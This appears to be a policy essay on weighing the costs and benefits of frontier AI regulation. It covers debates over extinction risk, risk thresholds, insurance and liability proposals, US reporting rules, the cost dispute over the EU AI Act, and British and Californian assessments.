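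Katja Grace, who has led large surveys of AI researchers, disputes how much society would lose by halting AI. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) calls the stakes of overregulation "minuscule" beside those of underregulation and thinks a society that stopped AI would be unlikely to stay stopped for an extremely long time. If so, strict rules would delay AI's benefits but not eliminate them. Grace offers this as a quick personal impression, and nuclear power is a discouraging precedent, since some countries that stopped building reactors have never resumed. But the distinction between delay and permanent loss matters because officials can compare the finite loss from a ten-year delay with a reduction in extinction risk.

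### Radical uncertainty

The economist Tyler Cowen draws the opposite lesson from ignorance. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) argues that nobody can foresee the results of AI, just as nobody at the start of printing or fossil fuels foresaw where they would lead. He recommends "radical agnosticism", under which every specific scenario is unlikely, including extinction. He thinks that long arguments about AI risk create an illusion of predictability. He also thinks they tend towards pessimism, because it is easier to describe how things might be destroyed than how a changed society would work.

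Cowen supports work on aligning AI with human aims and doesn't infer that AI is safe, but he argues that going ahead is better than slowing down. In his view, Americans have lived through an unusually calm period that is ending anyway, so slowing AI would not preserve it. He thinks AI at least offers large benefits, help with other existential risks and a longer period of American leadership. If the United States waited, China might shape the technology instead, and Cowen sees no realistic prospect of international cooperation. On the economist Russ Roberts's show (*My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, 2023), he added that people worried about AI are too ready to reduce freedom and empower the state over an uncertain risk.

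Scott Alexander replied on his blog Astral Codex Ten in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to infer "it will be fine" from "we have no idea what will happen". Alexander imagines astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, but few people would find that reassuring.

Alexander considers several ways to repair Cowen's argument. One is to use a base rate, reasoning that past inventions haven't killed everyone, so this one probably won't. But someone could equally count the times a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor, and get a base rate near 100%. Another is to argue that extinction is only one of many possible futures. But then its probability depends on how finely someone divides up the others, and listing a hundred harmless reasons for the starship's visit wouldn't make it any safer. Alexander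 himself estimates a 33% chance that AI causes human extinction.

Alexander's reply rightly rejects ignorance as a reason for calm, but he goes too far in adding that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. That is a version of the principle of insufficient reason, which treats unknown possibilities as equally likely and which Sunstein calls essentially arbitrary. Alexander also doesn't answer the claim that slowing down has dangers of its own. Cowen's agnosticism undermines his case on that point, because if nobody can foresee the medium-term effects of AI, he can't know that restraint would leave Americans with little in return.

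Cowen has since kept to the same position. The Free Press' *Tyler Cowen* page summarises his article of 15 March 2026, "How to Lose the AI Arms Race", as saying that government brakes on AI are tempting but that America's enemies won't apply them. Yglesias (2026) reports in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* that by September Cowen was challenging people who worry about AI to make predictions that investors could use. Yglesias replies that such people have mostly given him optimistic investment advice, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and that it paid off well. Markets are a poor test of extinction forecasts in any case, because nobody would survive to profit from a correct one.

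### Setting a limit on risk

A regulator could set a maximum acceptable risk instead of pricing each precaution. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives examples from older industries. In American aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

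Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) proposed similar limits in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). A risk threshold is the highest acceptable likelihood of a given kind and severity of harm. The alternative in common use is a capability threshold, a capability that a model must not have unless its developer has added certain safeguards. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung think risk thresholds are more principled, because they refer to the harm itself, but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore advise companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and to base most decisions on the capability thresholds.

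Suppose, for example, that the risk threshold is an increase of 1 in 10,000 in the yearly chance of a biological attack with 1,000 deaths. Suppose also that analysts think 20 groups a year would try, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. A model that could guide a novice through every step would raise each group's chance to 1 in 10,000. The total risk would rise by about 18 in 10,000, or 18 times the limit, so the company would set its capability threshold below that level of help and test whether its models reach it.

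If only one group a year would try, the same model raises the risk by 0.9 in 10,000 and passes. Testing the model cannot show how many groups would try. Weak estimates of that number make a risk threshold unreliable, along with any capability threshold derived from it, but engineers can check the capability threshold before each release without repeating the argument about attackers.

Ziosi and colleagues also find that capability thresholds often neglect outside conditions, such as who the attackers are, and that companies often leave out the safety margins that European guidance requires. They report that some developers measure only the risk a model adds compared with existing models, possibly including a competitor's. If each new model is only slightly riskier than the last, total risk can keep rising without any company crossing its own threshold.

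The review also judges cost-benefit analysis "poorly suited to safety-critical, high-uncertainty environments" because it handles public goods and unquantifiable harms poorly. This judgment concerns how organisations choose between options such as releasing or delaying a model, so it does not automatically extend to government rules. The review describes the suitability of the alternatives for frontier AI, including robust decision making, as largely untested. Setting a risk threshold still involves a trade-off, because choosing 1 in 10,000 over 1 in a million means deciding how much benefit to give up for safety.

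### Pricing imagined disasters

Analysts could improve the estimates by describing possible disasters in much more detail. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) models this approach on terrorism insurance. A US government programme asks insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta.

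Under their proposal, an agency or other body would write a similar account of an AI disaster. In one example, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent, makes it in a borrowed laboratory and leaves traces in twenty New York subway cars, and 5,000 people then ride in them. Insurance underwriters, working separately from the writers, estimate the yearly probability of the event and the loss it would cause. The agency combines these estimates with evidence from real incidents, publishes the result and writes another scenario.

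The expected yearly loss from a scenario is λ × ξ, where λ is the expected number of times it happens per year and ξ is the average loss each time. If an analyst who doesn't write scenarios has probability π of thinking of this one, their estimate will be too low by (1 − π) × λ × ξ on average. For example, a disaster with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 and a loss of $200 billion has an expected loss of $200 million a year. An analyst with a 25% chance of thinking of it would leave out $150 million a year on average.

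The formula shows what agencies lose by considering only past events, but it uses the underwriters' estimates as the standard. Carpenter and colleagues allow for random errors in the loss figures and assume that these average out to zero. If most underwriters share the same mistaken idea of AI, further rounds would repeat the mistake. There is no real disaster to check their answers against, and nobody will think of some of the dangers. The method would probably work best for events like the subway attack, because underwriters know a good deal about poisoning, transport and medical costs but have no comparable knowledge of AI systems escaping human control.

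### Making developers pay

The law professor Gabriel Weil would have the government set fewer of these numbers in advance. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposes strict liability for harms from dangerous AI development, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. Developers, who usually know more about their systems than a regulator does, would then have a reason to estimate the risks themselves and to buy any precaution that cost less than the damages it avoided.

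Ordinary damages cannot deter a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer or destroy the courts. Weil therefore proposes that courts award punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal an uninsurable risk, such as an AI system that causes limited harm while escaping control. Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 in a million chance of the $1,283 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of about $1.3 billion. If the release also carries a 1 in 100 chance of a near miss that reveals this risk, a court would have to award about $130 billion after the near miss for the developer's expected damages at release to equal the expected loss.

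Few companies could pay that, so Weil would also require insurance. Insurers would then have to estimate a model's risk before its release, and could charge more for a dangerous model, demand safeguards or refuse to cover it. Insurance can also make a company less careful, because the insurer bears part of the loss. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers reduce harm only when their monitoring outweighs this effect. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, recommends a narrow mandate for catastrophic risks and a specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by a few major developers.

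To set the punitive award, a judge or jury would still have to estimate how likely the catastrophe had been when the company released the model, and how much it would have cost. Forecasters dispute these figures, and jurors would have less time to study them than forecasters do. Judges might also reduce the award, because the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensatory damages would be constitutional.

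The remaining objection is that nobody can pay the damages after an extreme catastrophe. Weil's answer is punitive damages, which make the developer pay part of the cost earlier, but they depend on a near miss coming first and a court recognising it. If the catastrophe came without a near miss, deterrence would rest on the safeguards that insurers had demanded, and an insurer has little financial reason to guard against losses far beyond what it could pay.

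## Estimating the costs, and what official assessments counted

The costs of a rule for frontier AI are compliance, delay and products that never appear. Officials can estimate compliance costs by asking companies how many hours each task takes. To estimate the cost of a delay, they have to know how long the rule holds a product back and what the product is worth. If a product never appears, they don't know what it would have been or whether the rule was the reason.

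Compliance costs are the easiest to count, but they may not be the largest. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier 2026) cites government figures on the environmental impact statements that US agencies write before major projects. A statement typically costs $250,000 to $2 million and takes an average of 1,675 days, more than four and a half years. For a large project, the delay can easily cost more than preparing the statement.

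### The case for analysis first

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has long argued for "permissionless innovation", meaning that people should be free to try a new technology unless critics can show that it would do serious harm. On this view, before officials write a new rule, they should have to show what problem existing law fails to solve and what the rule would cost. Voters notice the harm a new product does but not the cure a company decided not to develop, so politicians have more reason to worry about the harm, but a formal analysis requires them to consider both.

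Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Levine (2025) argues in *Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation* that the long-run cost of regulation is "the projects, products, and innovations that never materialize". Many industries can build on AI, as they do on electricity, so a rule on the models themselves affects all of them. Levine wants states to review their existing laws first, and to set up sandboxes where companies can test products with some relief from the rules.

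Small losses of growth also compound. If AI rules lowered US growth by a tenth of a percentage point a year, after twenty years the economy would be about 2% smaller than it would have been without them. At the economy's present size, that is a loss of roughly $600 billion a year. Mercatus researchers estimated in 2016 that the economy would have been about a quarter larger by 2012 if federal regulation had stayed at its 1980 level. Their model measures output and largely leaves out the benefits the rules were meant to produce, such as fewer deaths.

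Levine doesn't estimate the loss for AI. He points out that the seven largest US technology companies are worth 20 times as much as the seven largest in the EU, and calls European regulation a key cause. But Europe also has less venture capital and a more divided market, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects from those of regulation.

Researchers can sometimes produce better estimates. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a working paper which found that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, drove about a third of apps off the Google Play store and reduced consumer surplus, the value users get beyond what they pay, by about a third. The researchers could observe a whole market of apps before and after the law. A frontier AI rule would apply to a handful of developers, and an analyst would have to guess which models they would otherwise have built, what people would have done with them and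 how much the rule changed either.

Estimates of catastrophe have the same gaps, so an official who refuses to count catastrophic harms because they are speculative should also refuse to count speculative benefits of innovation, such as new cures. Lost innovation is still somewhat easier to study, because economists can learn from many past technologies and rules. That is a reason to include it as a range with stated assumptions, and to treat catastrophe the same way.

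### If AI does the paperwork

O'Keefe and Frazier, who place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over AI regulation, both expect AI to make compliance much cheaper. They think AI agents will be able to run safety tests, watch for incidents and write the reports that regulators require. Some work, such as guarding a data centre, will still need people. Automation also cannot shorten a mandatory waiting period, such as a six-month ban on distributing a model's weights. Delay and lost products would therefore make up a growing share of a rule's cost, and estimates based on staff hours would become less useful to officials.

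O'Keefe and Frazier also propose an "automatability trigger", under which a rule takes effect only once software can do most of the compliance work. In their example, a ban on the unauthorised export of models that help novices engineer pathogens would wait for a tool that could identify such models for at most $10,000 each, with error rates of 1% or less. This would protect small companies from large testing bills. But they accept that the dangerous models might arrive before the tool, and a pathogen rule that took effect late could lose most of its value.

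### Reports to the Commerce Department

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that frontier developers report to the government every quarter. The proposal (Federal Register, 2024) covered companies that trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations or owned a very large computing cluster. They would answer questions about how they protected their models and what they had found when testing for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons. The department expected between zero and 15 companies to qualify, and estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total.

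The estimate of 5,000 hours did not include a dollar figure. At $100.61 an hour, the rate that economists working for California used for lawyers, those hours would cost about $500,000, or $34,000 for each of 15 companies. Trade groups told the department that the estimate was far too low. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) cites a technology executive who put the cost at up to $815,500 per company per year, which would come to about $12 million a year for 15 companies.

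Rinehart also asked three chatbots how many hours a company would need in the first year. Claude's estimate was 1,140, Grok's 380 and ChatGPT's 280, while the official figure works out at 333. Rinehart concludes that official estimates are probably too low, but for this rule only Claude's estimate offers much support. A 2018 government audit of 200 paperwork estimates found errors in both directions. One estimate was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours.

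The department described the benefits only in words. It said reports would help the government judge which models were safe and secure enough for defence work, and prepare for enemies who used AI to develop weapons. The risk of catastrophe was therefore one reason for the rule, but the department did not estimate its probability or cost. It classed the rule as "significant", but Executive Order 12866 requires a full quantified analysis only for economically significant rules.

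A break-even calculation would have been simple. Even at $12 million a year, the reports would be worth their cost if they cut the yearly chance of the $1,283 trillion catastrophe by about 1 in 100 million. It is less clear whether they would cut it at all, because a report reduces risk only if somebody acts on it.

The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* supported collecting the data but objected to using computing power as the trigger. It also warned that the rule would burden open-source projects, but did not estimate by how much. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule.

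The department does not have to publish drafts of export controls, because Congress exempted them from notice and comment and from the usual form of court review. In January 2025 it issued the AI diffusion rule, which limited exports of advanced chips to most countries, as an interim final rule, and in May it announced that it would rescind the rule. The department used the same procedure for a rule on remote access to chips, which took effect on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). That rule requires licences for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Outsiders had no draft cost estimate to challenge in either case, although lost chip sales could cost far more than 15 companies' paperwork.

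### The €31 billion dispute

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 with an impact assessment, which drew its cost figures from a study by the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, took a typical AI system that costs €170,000 to develop and priced five requirements for it:

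| Requirement | Cost per system |
|---|---|
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Documents and records | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total is 17% of the development cost. The study assumes that only 10% of systems would be high-risk and have to meet the requirements, and that by 2025 companies would be doing about a third of the work anyway. Including certification, it estimates the cost to the EU at €1.45 billion in 2025, and its yearly figures for 2021 to 2025 add up to €4.4 billion.

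Mueller (2021), in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, gave a much larger figure for the Center for Data Innovation. He wrote that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. The study's authors replied in CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) that he had probably applied their 17% to the highest forecast of all AI investment. The arithmetic supports them. That forecast comes to €182 billion for 2021 to 2025, and the steps from there to the study's total are:

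| Calculation for 2021–2025 | Cost |
|---|---|
| 17.2% of all forecast AI investment | €31.3 billion |
| Counting only the 10% assumed to be high-risk | €3.1 billion |
| Leaving out work companies would do anyway | €2.4 billion |
| Adding certification | €4.4 billion |

Nearly all of the gap comes from the share of systems that count as high-risk. Mueller said this share was the central issue in the debate, in remarks quoted in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). His report classed sectors worth about 35% of the economy as high-risk, and applying that share would reduce the first figure in the table to about €11 billion. CEPS answered that the Act covers particular uses rather than whole sectors. In education, for example, it covers systems that assess students or decide who gets a place.

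CEPS was right about the text, but its 10% figure was also an assumption. Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, doubted that figure in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* because the Act defined high-risk systems so broadly. Voss wanted the Parliament's analysts to do a substitute assessment. The investment forecast was also uncertain, and the lower of the two available to the Commission would have reduced Mueller's total to less than €14 billion.

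The two sides also disagreed about the costs to small companies. Mueller put the cost of a single high-risk product at up to €400,000, most of it for setting up a quality management system. Commission staff left such systems out, saying that most companies that make AI already had one. CEPS accepted that a small company without one would face this cost, but pointed out that it would pay for the set-up only once.

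The Commission estimated lower costs than its contractors did. It left out the costs of robustness, which it expected companies to ensure anyway, and human oversight, which it treated as a cost to users. That brought the cost to between €6,000 and €7,000 per system after allowing for existing practice. For 2025 the Commission expected €100 million to €500 million in compliance costs and about €100 million for verification, less than half of the €1.45 billion in the contractors' study. Haataja and Bryson (2021) stress in *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?* that the Commission's assessment and the contractors' study are separate sources, a distinction that the Center for Data Innovation apparently missed.

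None of these totals includes the cost of delay. Renda and colleagues call delayed market entry a major opportunity cost but do not estimate it, and they leave out fees for outside lawyers and consultants. ITIF's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), a summary of Mueller's report, lists deterred investment in start-ups among the "unquantifiable" costs that his analysis excludes. That exclusion is in tension with his forecast that AI investment would fall by almost 20%.

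The Commission described the benefits in words, including safer products, better protection of rights and more public trust, and used plus signs to compare its policy options. It accepted that some products might become unprofitable, such as recruitment software that makes money only if the seller doesn't have to stop it discriminating against women. The Commission wrote that in such a case the right to equal treatment prevails over the lost business, a question that no estimate of compliance costs could have settled. It put no money value on the harms the Act would prevent, so its calculations left out catastrophic harm.

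### Frontier models and the simplification package

The 2021 assessment dealt mainly with particular uses of AI, such as recruitment and exam marking. EU legislators added duties on general-purpose models during the negotiations that followed, apparently without a new impact assessment. The EU therefore had an official cost estimate for a €170,000 recruitment tool but none for a frontier model, which costs far more to build and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Under the final Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and its developer must assess and reduce systemic risks.

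The Commission proposed changes to the AI Act in November 2025 as part of a package to simplify digital law. It said the package would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, though this includes savings from changes to data and cybersecurity rules. EU officials said delays in preparing technical standards had made compliance more burdensome than they had expected. Neither the Commission nor its contractors had estimated the cost of this extra burden in 2021.

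EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, criticises the Commission in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) for relying on talks with industry and providing no robust impact assessment, even though the changes delay some obligations and weaken transparency. The criticism is fair, because protection lost through a delay is a cost of the package that the €5 billion doesn't include. Mueller's number also remained in use after the rebuttal. It appears in the headline of The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, which cites sources from 2025.

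### Britain and California

For its 2023 white paper on AI, the British government compared doing nothing with three other options. Under the first, existing regulators would apply a set of principles voluntarily. Under the second, they would have a legal duty to consider the principles, and a central body would support them. Under the third, a new AI regulator would impose its own requirements. The government preferred the second option but planned to start without the legal duty. Its impact assessment estimated costs to business but did not quantify important benefits, including avoided harm, so the total excluded any benefit from preventing a catastrophe.

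In California, the amount of analysis a rule gets depends on who makes it. When legislators consider a bill, the appropriations committees estimate what it would cost the state government. For one bill on children's chatbots, they estimated that a proposed standards board would cost $7.5 million to $15 million a year. By contrast, a state agency must publish a full assessment of the effects on businesses and the public if its regulation would have an economic impact of more than $50 million in a year.

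SB 1047 was a bill, so California never produced a full economic assessment of it. It would have required developers to test and safeguard models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Supporters said it mostly required large companies to do what they had already promised. Opponents said the threat of liability would discourage developers from releasing open models. Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom in August 2024 that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but said it was not certain of this and gave no figures. Newsom vetoed the bill in September. He objected that smaller models might be just as dangerous and that the bill could hold back useful innovation, but did not estimate either effect.

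A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Its compliance costs should be lower than SB 1047's because it relies mainly on disclosure. Critics warned that separate state laws would subject companies to different duties in different states. SB 53 also passed without an official estimate of what developers would pay or how much risk it would remove.

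California's privacy agency, by contrast, had to publish a full assessment of its rules on cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and automated decisions. Its economists put the first-year cost at about $3.4 billion, including $2 billion for the audits. They estimated that each risk assessment would take 120 hours at $56.40 an hour, or $6,768 per business. They then calculated the total cost if 25%, 50% or 100% of 52,326 businesses had to do one, and averaged the three results to get $207 million.

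Rinehart objects to the averaging and instead assumes that every business must comply, which gives $354 million. That looks too high, because the duty applies only to businesses whose use of personal data poses a significant risk. The official figures for the risk assessments are $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million a year afterwards, which add up to about $450 million to $700 million over ten years at a 2% discount rate. Rinehart uses the same figures but puts the ten-year cost at $4 billion to $7 billion. Rinehart's ten-year total for automated decisions, $18 billion to $28 billion, also appears to be ten times too high. Readers can find such errors because the agency's economists published their hours, wages and business counts, which nobody did for SB 1047 or SB 53.
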